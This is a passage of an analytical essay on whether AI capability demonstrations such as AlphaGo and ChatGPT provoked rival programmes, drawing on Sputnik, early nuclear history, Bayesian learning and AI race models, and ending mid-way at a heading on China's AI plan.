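# AI capability demonstrations that provoked rivals, and responsibility for showing what is possible

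## What a capability demonstration is and what it can tell a rival

Several times in the past decade, a company has shown the public what its AI system could do, and a competitor or government has then started, expanded or sped up its own programme. In one of the two best-known cases, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the Go matches had helped prompt the plan, and Quartz and The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) both relayed their account.

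The other case is ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within a month, The New York Times reported that Google had declared an internal "code red", meaning that a competitive threat took priority over other work. The threat was to Google's search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), and Google began moving staff onto competing AI products.

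DeepMind and OpenAI showed that something could be done, and others chose what to do next. Neither company built anything for the Chinese government or for Google's search business. How far a company is responsible for what others build after its demonstration depends partly on one's view of responsibility and partly on facts: what the others learned from the demonstration, what they decided, and how much sooner they acted because of it.

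### Demonstrations and their neighbours

A capability demonstration shows publicly that an AI system can do something. It may be a match, a product launch, a benchmark result (a score on a standard test) or an announcement. The demonstrator is the company or laboratory that gives the demonstration. A rival is a competing company or a government that may respond by building its own systems.

Scholars of military strategy use the same term. Montgomery argues in *Signals of strength* (2019) that outsiders find a country's military strength hard to gauge, so a state that wants to deter an enemy or reassure an ally may have to show what it has. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, describes a trade-off between the political advantage of signalling a secret capability and the wartime advantage of keeping it hidden. A general who stages a demonstration for an adversary wants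 the adversary to react, but an AI company usually has customers, investors and other scientists in view as well, so it may not be trying to make a rival react.

A company can demonstrate a capability without publishing its method, releasing a product or handing over the technology. Publishing a method means explaining how the system works and how its makers built it. Releasing a product lets people use the system, though they may not see inside it. Handing over the technology means giving someone the code, the trained model and the machines. The people who watched AlphaGo win saw its moves but did not receive the program.

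One event often combines a demonstration with a product release or a transfer of technology. The launch of ChatGPT was both a demonstration and a product release, since anyone could try the chatbot, but OpenAI kept the model on its own computers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model as open source in early 2025, it demonstrated a capability, released a product and handed over technology. In a restricted release, a company publicly announces what a system can do but gives it only to selected users, so the demonstration reaches far more people than the product does. These combinations make it hard to isolate the demonstration's effect on a rival, because a rival that responds to ChatGPT may be responding to the proof of what is possible, to the product or to the customers it is losing.

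### What an audience can learn

The least a rival can learn from a capability demonstration is that the capability is possible. This is feasibility information, the knowledge that something can be done without the knowledge of how to do it. The atomic bomb is the clearest example. In *Information Hazards*, a survey of the ways true information can lead to harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) writes that just demonstrating that such a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to copy it and succeed. He calls this an idea hazard. The general idea may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires", since the developer can work out the details. Preparation matters a good deal, because a country with no physicists could do little with the news that a bomb works.

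Method information is knowledge of how the demonstrator achieved the result. It corresponds to Bostrom's "data hazard", and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. DeepSeek's R1 is an example in AI, because engineers elsewhere could examine the model itself instead of guessing from its answers. Competitors can also learn the methods of a company that publishes nothing. Bostrom notes, in discussing trade secrets, that they watch how a firm makes and markets its products, take the products apart and hire its employees.

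A rival may know that a product is possible but doubt that anyone wants it, or fear that the public will not tolerate its faults. A demonstration can settle those doubts too, if it is a release that people can use or ignore. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's executives were publicly cautious about introducing new AI features at the time of ChatGPT. Then OpenAI released its chatbot, and the public took to it. The Decoder reports that this success surprised OpenAI and its partner Microsoft as well, so OpenAI also learned something about demand from the launch.

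A rival can also learn about its standing from a demonstration, namely that it is behind. Goldman (2025) reported that in December 2025, three years after Google's code red, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised his own alarm over Google's new model, Gemini 3. The model changed OpenAI's estimate of its own position; OpenAI already knew that a powerful chatbot was possible and that people would use one. Bostrom has a related category, the signalling hazard, in which an action gives away some hidden quality of whoever performs it.

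Last, a demonstration can persuade people to commit money and political effort now, even if it contains no new facts. Bostrom's attention hazard covers ideas already in the open literature, because an adversary faces a vast number of possible avenues and pointing to one shortens the search. Attention matters in legislatures too, since they have more causes than time to debate them. The Soviet Union's first satellite, launched in 1957, revealed nothing about American schools but made them an urgent subject. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure then suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and its sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act.

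A rival can learn about feasibility, method, demand, standing and attention separately from a demonstration, and which of these it learns about matters later in judging responsibility. A laboratory can change what its rivals know about the world by showing that something nobody had believed possible can be done. It can also embarrass a rival that already knew how to do it, which changes what that rival feels it must do.

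### Sputnik, 1957

Writers on AI races like to compare them to Sputnik, but the comparison is usually slightly inaccurate. The United States had announced plans for its own satellite more than two years before the Soviet launch of 4 October 1957, so the launch did not come out of nowhere and show Americans what was possible, as the popular version has it. In October 1954, a scientific meeting in Rome, with Soviet scientists present, had called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme planned for July 1957 to December 1958. On 29 July 1955, President Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, told reporters that the United States would launch one. Four days later, the Soviet academician Leonid Sedov promised a Soviet satellite "in the near future" at a press conference in Copenhagen.

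Hagerty's announcement showed an intention, not a capability, but it still spurred the Soviet side. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space*, a history that draws on material available since the Soviet collapse, compares the announcement to a starter's gun. In February 1956, Sergei Korolev, who ran the Soviet rocket programme, described the American plans to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev while asking for his support. Later that year Korolev received a report that a missile test at Cape Canaveral in September had been a failed attempt to launch a satellite. The report was wrong, but he cited the supposed attempt in January 1957 when he proposed replacing his heavy satellite with two much lighter ones that he could launch sooner. He was therefore hurrying partly in response to a demonstration that had never taken place. In the final days he moved the launch from 6 October to 4 October because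 he feared the Americans would launch first, during a conference in Washington.

The American government was in no such hurry. Eisenhower spent a meeting in May 1957 complaining that the cost of Vanguard, the American satellite project, had risen from $20 million to $110 million. His advisers had been warned about a Soviet satellite. From 1955 the Central Intelligence Agency forecast that one would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957, according to *Bad Idea*, an opinion essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, on the misuse of the Sputnik comparison. On 5 July 1957 the agency told the deputy secretary of defence that a launch might come as early as 17 September.

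The American government, then, learned almost nothing from the launch about whether satellites were feasible. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts*, issued five days after the launch, gave a timetable of a first test satellite in December and a fully instrumented one the following March. He added that the programme had "never been conducted as a race with other nations", and that merging it with military rocket work could have put an American satellite in orbit already. He was under attack and had reasons to say so, but the next few months bear him out fairly well. On 8 October he asked for an Army rocket, the Jupiter-C, to be made ready, and on 31 January 1958 it put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit. The Army already knew how to build the rocket, but had lacked permission to launch a satellite since 1955, when it lost the assignment to the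 Navy's Vanguard.

Sputnik shocked the American public because it suggested that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union. The Soviets had announced the first successful flight of their intercontinental missile, the R-7, on 27 August, but many Americans had not believed them. The same type of rocket then put Sputnik into orbit. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* records how widely people took this as confirmation that the Soviets had a working missile that the United States could not yet match. The launch may have given some evidence that a long-range missile was feasible, since it made the Soviet claim harder to dismiss as a boast, but the public was alarmed because the Soviets had the missile.

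Some of what the public concluded from Sputnik was false. CSIS assesses that the American and Soviet satellite efforts were roughly level, but newspapers and their readers inferred a wide Soviet lead because they had seen none of the intelligence that Eisenhower had. The launch was real, but Congress acted on that mistaken inference, so the case falls partly outside Bostrom's typology, which excludes false information. The Soviets also misjudged the launch's effect. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, did not give Sputnik its most prominent space until the American reaction became clear.

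Attention followed in quantity. The New York Times mentioned Sputnik in an average of eleven articles a day that October, and Congress opened hearings in November. Three institutional responses came out of the following year:

- The Defense Department gained the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on 7 February 1958. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces the agency's creation directly to the launch, while granting that both countries' satellite work was well known beforehand.
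- Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, and the new civilian space agency, NASA, began work on 1 October.
- The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September 1958. It paid for graduate fellowships, a thousand of them in the first year, along with a wider expansion of education.

Explorer 1 was in orbit before any of the three existed. They came too late to help the country catch up with Sputnik, but they make sense as a response to the belief that it had fallen behind.

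A Sputnik moment is an event that convinces a country or company that it has fallen behind and must respond at once. The belief can be wrong, so a country can have a Sputnik moment while it is level with its rival or even ahead. American politicians often use the phrase to call for spending. President Obama invoked "our Sputnik moment" in his 2011 State of the Union address to argue for investment in education, research and clean energy, as Remington recalls in *Why America Needs Another "Sputnik Moment" to Tackle National Challenges*. The Verge applied the comparison to China after AlphaGo, as did an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argued that China learned from the matches that AI would be critical and that the country was behind the West. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, rejects the label for DeepSeek's R1 because of the term's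 Cold War associations.

### Four terms for responsibility

In one sense, the people who launched Sputnik were plainly responsible for the creation of NASA, but in another sense it sounds odd to ask whether they were. Four terms help to distinguish these senses.

A person or body is causally responsible for an outcome if, as a matter of fact, their act helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if the outcome can fairly count for or against them, given what they knew and what else they could have done. Blame is the reproach a person deserves when they are morally responsible for something they ought not to have done. An intervening agent is a person or body whose own free choice comes between someone else's act and its later effect.

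Korolev's team, which launched Sputnik, has some causal responsibility for the creation of NASA. Whether the team deserves credit for that, or anyone deserves blame, is a separate question. Eisenhower and Congress chose to create the agency after the launch and could have decided otherwise. Likewise, China's State Council chose to issue its 2017 AI plan after AlphaGo, and Google's managers chose to declare a code red after ChatGPT.

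## How proof that something is possible changes a rival's plans

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the "largest single item of information" anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought that once a scientist knows a problem has an answer, his whole attitude to it changes, and he is "already some fifty per cent of his way" to finding it.

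Wiener took the idea from codebreaking. A codebreaker most needs to know that the message is not gibberish, since people who want to waste her time mix meaningless strings in with the real ones. If she has failed for a month, the cipher may be hard or the message may be meaningless. A physicist working on an unsolved problem has the same doubt about whether there is a solution. Wiener concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb was possible, and that it had revealed this to every potential enemy at once. Many countries had able scientists and good laboratories, so he expected the rest of the work to take "merely a few years anywhere in the world".

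Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and both editions of the book came out after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, so he was explaining an outcome he already knew. His reasoning can still be stated exactly, which makes it easier to see when the news matters.

### What failure and success teach

Suppose a laboratory has tried a method for some years without success. Either the method cannot work, or it works and the laboratory has been unlucky. Let p0 be the probability the laboratory gave the method at the start, and let λ be the yearly rate at which a working method produces a success. If the method works, the chance of t years without success is e^(−λt). If it does not work, that chance is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the laboratory's new belief:

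p = p0·e^(−λt) / (p0·e^(−λt) + 1 − p0)

The numerator is the probability that the method works but has produced nothing so far. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the method does not work. If a laboratory starts at even odds (p0 = 0.5) and λ = 0.5, the average wait for a success is two years. After two years with no success, e^(−λt) is about 0.37 and p is about 0.27.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) applies this formula to two competing firms. As long as both firms announce any success immediately, the exponent doubles, because each firm also learns from the other's failure. With the numbers above, two years of joint failure would lower belief to 0.12. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms that do not know how easy an innovation is become pessimistic in the same way.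 They reduce their research spending as years pass without success, and may leave the race.

A single success ends the decline. In Song and Zhao's model, one announced success raises both firms' belief that the method works to 1, because a method that does not work can never succeed. Outside the model, belief should rise to somewhat less than 1, because the demonstrator may have staged the event to flatter the system, used a different method, or had computers and data that the rival cannot get. For a convincing demonstration, 0.9 is reasonable.

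The more pessimistic the rival had become, therefore, the more it learns. A rival at 0.27 more than triples its estimate, while one already at 0.9 learns almost nothing about feasibility. The American government was roughly that confident that a satellite was possible when Sputnik went up.

### Why the same news can provoke or deter

A rival's decision to invest depends on the cost and the prize as well as its belief that the project can succeed. Suppose the project would cost the rival 40 units of money and the first to succeed would win a prize of 100. At a belief of 0.27, the expected prize is 27, so the rival would lose 13 on average and stays out. It would need a belief of at least 0.4 to break even. If a laboratory started at even odds, its belief would drop below that level after about ten months without success.

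Then another company demonstrates the capability. The rival's belief rises to 0.9, but first place is taken, so its decision depends on what second place is worth. If second place is worth 60, the expected return is 54, and the rival enters with an expected gain of 14. If second place is worth 40, the expected return is 36, and the rival stays out because it would expect to lose 4. With these numbers, it enters whenever second place is worth more than about 44.

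The demonstration can even make a rival abandon a project it has already started. With even odds of success and the full prize still open, the project had an expected gain of 10. The rival would quit on learning that second place was worth 40, even though it had also just learned that the method almost certainly works.

These calculations assume that a rival loses nothing by staying out, which is often untrue for an established company. Competitive pressure is the loss a rival can expect if it does not respond. Suppose the demonstrator's product would take 20 from the rival's existing business, and that responding would prevent this. Entering at an expected loss of 4 is then better than staying out and losing 20, so the rival takes on a project it would have rejected if staying out lost it nothing. A rival that had put the probability of feasibility at 0.9 all along would also enter, even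 though the demonstration taught it nothing about feasibility. A rival that still put it at 0.27 would stay out, because it would expect to lose about 29 by entering.

Coming second tends to be valuable where customers want more than one supplier or a country will not depend on a foreign one, but it has little value where a patent or a dominant network shuts out everyone but the first. A demonstrator who expects to scare competitors away is assuming that latecomers will be shut out.

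### What the formal models find

Economists have studied such races for decades, but for a long time they assumed that everyone knew how hard the problem was. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) drops that assumption. The hazard rate is the λ in the formula above, and the firms in Choi's model do not know it. When one firm succeeds at an intermediate stage, the other is behind and less likely to win, but it has also learned that the project may not be so hard, or in Choi's phrase, "If you can do that, why not me?" Which effect is larger depends on the case, as in the example with second place at 60 or 40. Choi also offers the model as a possible explanation of why firms sometimes shelve innovations, since a firm that expects its success to encourage a competitor has a reason to keep quiet.

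According to Song and Zhao, Choi's result depends on the assumption that no firm can hide a success. In their model, firms can. Two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible, each pays a running cost, and either can quit without the other noticing. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, which earns a reward but lets the other firm start on the second stage too, or keep it secret and work on the second stage alone. The model has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms follow the same strategy and neither would gain by changing its own. In this equilibrium, a firm that succeeds early discloses its solution, but one that succeeds later keeps it secret because its competitor has grown pessimistic and may soon give up. A firm that has not succeeded by a certain time quits.

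In Song and Zhao's model, the discouraged competitor never learns the encouraging news, even though it would have changed that competitor's plans the most. The model therefore shows that rivals don't always find out about a success. It fits AI demonstrations less well in one respect, because disclosure in the model reveals the solution itself. A developer who can publicize an AI capability without revealing the method gives away less than the firms in the model do, and so has less reason to stay silent.

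In these models, the rival decides whether to carry on. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead ask how carefully a fixed number of teams will work when all are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

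Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

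In both columns, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge has no special reason to take risks, whereas a leader who sees a competitor close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. The second column shows an exception to the general pattern. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer if they all know everything than if each knows only about itself.

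A capability demonstration moves teams down this table, since everyone learns how good the leader is. It can also add a team. In the high-enmity case with full knowledge, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. The model does not predict whether anyone would join, because the number of teams is fixed from the start. The teams also choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another afterwards.

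Two papers from 2026 let rivals react to each other, and information is considerably more helpful in them. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its competitor's. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit, because past a certain level of risk a firm knows that if it stops, its competitor will see this and prefer to stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

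Fudenberg and Koh also model distrust by letting each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, faster information can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

The second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to how AI companies work, since they use strong models internally before the public hears of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. To pace themselves, both firms would advance at g. New capabilities stay hidden for a period L before the firm deploys them, so a firm that breaks this arrangement can race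 unseen for that long and build a lead of L × (1 − g). If safety advances at half of top speed and the lag is a year, that lead equals six months' development at full speed.

Whether pacing can survive this depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its competitor's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is too profitable for any equilibrium to sustain pacing, whatever the lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the lag. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, those thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is between the two thresholds and the hazard never rises above the upper one, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

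Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it often helps. They disagree mostly because the firms they study can do different things with it. When firms choose only once and simultaneously, learning that a competitor is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. In a race with many decisions, a firm can hold back on condition that its rival does too, and it needs information to check that the rival is complying. A capability demonstration is poorly suited to this because it shows that a company has advanced, at a time the company chose, but not whether it has since slowed down. Regular reports on what a company is running internally would work better.

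In both 2026 papers, the firms also know from the start that the technology can be built, so neither model contains feasibility information. The case for a feasibility effect rests on the older work that builds on Choi, all of which is theoretical. Those older models show that the effect is coherent and can run in either direction, but they cannot show how large it has been.

### Ideas and data

In the investment example, feasibility information raises the rival's belief that the project can succeed, while method information mainly lowers the project's cost or shortens the time to a result. This is one way to quantify Bostrom's distinction between idea hazards and data hazards.

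Proof that a method works and publication of the method can affect the same rival differently. The rival that stayed out because second place was worth only 40 already puts the probability that the method works at 0.9. More proof would hardly move it, because even at complete certainty it would only break even. But if someone publishes the method and the rival's cost falls from 40 to 20, the project has an expected gain of 16 and the rival goes ahead. Where the obstacle was doubt, a demonstration may be enough without publication.

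Wiener gives a rough idea of how much delay missing information about methods can cause. During the Second World War, three separate American military projects ran into the same type of integral equation. Secrecy kept their staffs from comparing notes, so the solution took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably much more. These were skilled people, and the answer was available elsewhere in the government they worked for.

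Real disclosures seldom contain only an idea or only data. A published method usually proves that the thing works, and a demonstration usually gives some hint of the method. When DeepSeek reproduced the kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had already shown, for instance, it knew such a model was possible and also had OpenAI's public product to study. Ideas and data are also hard to separate in the early history of nuclear weapons, but the documents are unusually good.

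### Nuclear physicists in 1939

The discovery of fission became public almost immediately. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their experiments in Germany in January 1939, and *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939), published in *Nature* on 11 February, explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Physicists did not yet know whether the split released further neutrons. If each split released more than one neutron on average, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and a chain reaction might follow.

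According to the historian Spencer Weart, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about this possibility since 1933, before anyone knew about fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading nuclear physicist in France. By his own account, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he asked that the physicists of England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and that nobody publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons.

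In March, separate experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi in the same building at Columbia University, and another by Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, all found that uranium fission released neutrons. The count was about two for each neutron absorbed, according to OSTI, the information office of the US Department of Energy. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. After the Paris team's paper appeared in *Nature* on 18 March, Fermi saw no further point in silence.

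Szilard's group tried again that spring, with Niels Bohr's help. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their results. Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because an American journal had already printed one letter on the subject. His refusal was enough to undo the arrangement, as one would expect when several laboratories can discover the same secret independently.

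In April, about a month after the French paper, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the latest work in nuclear physics. They thought it would make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and they warned that the first country to have it would gain an enormous advantage. A published result had led people in a hostile state to ask for a weapons programme within weeks. Their letter addressed both parts of the decision to invest by arguing that the weapon could probably be built and that a country would lose a great deal by coming second.

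It is less clear that Szilard's plan would have prevented the letter. Three experiments had produced the same result in the same month, and German physicists had the fission papers and could have measured the neutrons themselves. Withholding the French paper would perhaps have delayed them by some months. The news also did not prompt every government to act. Szilard complained that from June 1939 to April 1940 nobody in the United States ran an experiment on whether a chain reaction was possible, although the US government had the same information as the German government and Szilard was there to press for action.

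Secrecy worked better a little later, when it covered a measurement. A reactor needs a material to slow neutrons down, and graphite was a cheap candidate if it did not absorb too many of them. At Szilard's urging, Fermi did not publish his favourable figure for graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured the absorption at more than twice Fermi's value, probably because his graphite contained impurities, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Two members of the French team, by then working in Cambridge, made a similar mistake, but they were on the Allied side and could check their result against Fermi's, which Bothe could not do. The Germans had known since 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible, but in 1941 they still lacked a reliable figure for graphite. Their programme had many other troubles, so this alone does not explain its failure.

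### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 looks like the purest capability demonstration on record. Two weeks later Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his security apparatus, in charge of a special committee with priority access to the country's labour and materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which fits Wiener's "few years".

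But the Soviet government already had some information. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov had written to Stalin that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and that this silence probably meant secret military work. Under the learning formula, silence is a sign of failure, but that holds only while people expect a success to be announced. Song and Zhao account for this in their model, where a competitor's silence lowers belief more slowly once firms start hiding their results. Flerov went further and took the silence as a sign of progress.

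A small Soviet bomb programme began in 1943, and its scientists received technical information that no demonstration could have given them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, passed Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed that design. Smyth's report, which the American government released to the public within a week of Hiroshima, also outlined the main industrial routes.

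The Soviet programme grew so sharply in the weeks after Hiroshima that the bombing must have added something to what the Soviets already knew. It confirmed that the spies' reports were not the planted disinformation Beria had feared, and it showed Stalin what it would mean to face the United States without a bomb of his own. The confirmation was evidence that a bomb was feasible, but Soviet confidence in that was already high, and the competitive pressure probably counted for more. The pace after 1945 depended heavily on finding enough uranium and building reactors, which neither the explosion nor the stolen design could supply.

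A fair test of Wiener's claim would need a capable country that knew about Hiroshima but had no other source of knowledge about the bomb. Britain and France do not meet this condition, because scientists from both had worked on the Allied project during the war. The Soviet case fits his figure of fifty per cent, but it fits a much smaller figure equally well, because Soviet physicists had a bomb design before Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work.

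## AlphaGo and the governments of China and South Korea

DeepMind disclosed far more about its work than the wartime bomb builders had. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search", published in *Nature* on 28 January 2016, described how AlphaGo worked and reported that it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none the previous October. Specialists anywhere could study the method about six weeks before the March match that made AlphaGo famous, so if a government first took notice in March, it was responding to something other than the method.

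### The matches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and there are soon more possible continuations than any computer can search. AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Its policy networks proposed promising moves, and its value networks estimated which side was winning. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), an article on Chinese military thinking, explains that DeepMind trained the program first on games between human experts and then by having it play against itself. Quartz recalled that as late as 2014 people had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to be another decade away. AlphaGo therefore gave AI researchers new information about what was feasible.

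AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one. Fourteen months later, at the Future of Go Summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it won all three games against Ke Jie. Ke wrote before the match that "the future belongs to AI". He said some of the program's moves would never occur in a game between humans.

The Seoul match had an enormous audience in China, though nobody seems to know how large. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched. DeepMind's figure is over 200 million worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's. Search traffic is a better guide to the Chinese public's interest in the match. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a University of Oxford study of Chinese AI policy, cites a Chinese institute's finding that searches for "artificial intelligence"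 on Baidu, the country's main search engine, rose more sharply just after AlphaGo's victory than at any other time in 2016.

Chinese censors, by contrast, told websites that the Wuzhen match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception", according to Kania, although official media covered the event extensively. She suggests that Google's name may have been the problem, since the company had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking, and its services were still blocked. Ding gives wounded national pride as another possible reason. The ban prevented a live national audience for the event that supposedly justified the AI plan that the government published eight weeks later.

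### Two professors and a venture capitalist

The claim that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment goes back mainly to the two professors who spoke to The New York Times. Paul Mozur's report, published the same day as the plan, did not name them, and later accounts describe them differently. Quartz wrote that they had advised China on AI, and that they said the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. Ding wrote that they had consulted on the plan itself, and that they called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Ding's version makes a much stronger claim about AlphaGo's influence, although both accounts come from Mozur's report.

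Advisers of this kind would have heard how officials talked about AI before and after March 2016, which hardly anyone outside the government could know. They were less likely to know why the State Council approved a plan, since it had to consider many proposals and ministries. They also had a stake in the story, because professors of AI benefit when the government believes it must catch up, and advisers benefit when their advice seems urgent. Because they were anonymous, nobody can check which meetings they attended. The comparison with Sputnik also suited an American newspaper, whose readers would understand it immediately.

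Lee popularized the phrase by using it as a chapter title in *AI Superpowers*. He knew Chinese entrepreneurs and investors well, so he is a good witness to their excitement after the Seoul match. He did not draft the plan, and his book appeared more than a year after Mozur's report, so his use of the phrase does not independently confirm what the professors said. His firm invests in Chinese AI companies, and a book about Chinese and American rivalry gains from a dramatic opening. Even so, Lee grants that the excitement fell somewhat short of the American reaction to Sputnik.

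These witnesses' accounts make it likely that the match impressed officials and investors, but they cannot establish what the government would have done without it. The dates of the government's decisions are more useful for judging that.

### What was under way before the match

The table sets the two matches among the main steps in Chinese AI policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council launches "Internet Plus", with AI as one item |
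| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of "AI 2.0" |
| 28 January 2016 | DeepMind publishes the AlphaGo paper |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science megaprojects, none of them on AI |
| 1 September 2016 | The academy convenes experts to draft an AI strategy to 2030 |
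| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI 2.0 as a sixteenth megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council issues its national AI plan |

Internet Plus, a 2015 policy, was a campaign to bring internet technology into the rest of the economy. AI was only its eleventh item, according to *China releases AI Plus policy*, a Geopolitechs article on a later Chinese AI policy. That item led to a separate three-year plan for AI in May 2016. The plan, published in translation by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, states that its purpose is to carry out the 2015 policy and does not mention AlphaGo. It proposed projects for smart homes, driverless cars, drones, security cameras, wearable devices and robots, along with shared computing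 and training data for deep learning. Its goal was for Chinese AI to be level with the rest of the world overall by 2018.

The plan came out about ten weeks after the Seoul match. Four agencies issued it jointly and had to agree on its contents, so they had probably done much of the work before the match. If AlphaGo had caused an immediate change of strategy, the plan would probably have set a higher goal or put new emphasis on basic research. Its goal of parity within two years was ambitious, but it was an industrial policy goal, and most of the planned projects were products.

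The academy's study is stronger evidence that Chinese planning did not begin with AlphaGo. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government on technology, approved a major project on an AI 2.0 strategy for China on 21 December 2015. DeepMind had already beaten Fan Hui by then but had not announced it, so the academy could not have been responding to that result.

AlphaGo was the most famous of many capability demonstrations that the Chinese government could have responded to, and engineers had been following the earlier ones. On a standard test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, the best error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to about 3 per cent by February 2016, compared with roughly 5 per cent for people. Companies had also been asking for state support. In March 2015 Robin Li, the chairman of Baidu, proposed a national "China Brain" project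 to China's main political advisory body.

Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former executive vice president of the academy, argued publicly for the study's approach in late 2016. He later headed the committee that advised the government on its AI strategy, according to CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* (2018), the translation of a list of official experts. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan recalled that AlphaGo's victory had "shocked much of the media", and he used the program as an example of turning large amounts of data into knowledge, but it was a small part of his argument. He began by noting that large technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011. He attributed AI's move into a new stage to the spread of the internet and sensors, growing demand from cities and industry, new research goals,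 and new sources of data.

Pan wanted the government to act, so he had every reason to use a frightening example if he thought it would help. He was writing in an engineering journal for readers who already knew about AlphaGo, and he may have argued differently to ministers in private. His article still shows that the academy had an argument for a national programme that did not depend on AlphaGo.

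### From the academy's study to the State Council's plan

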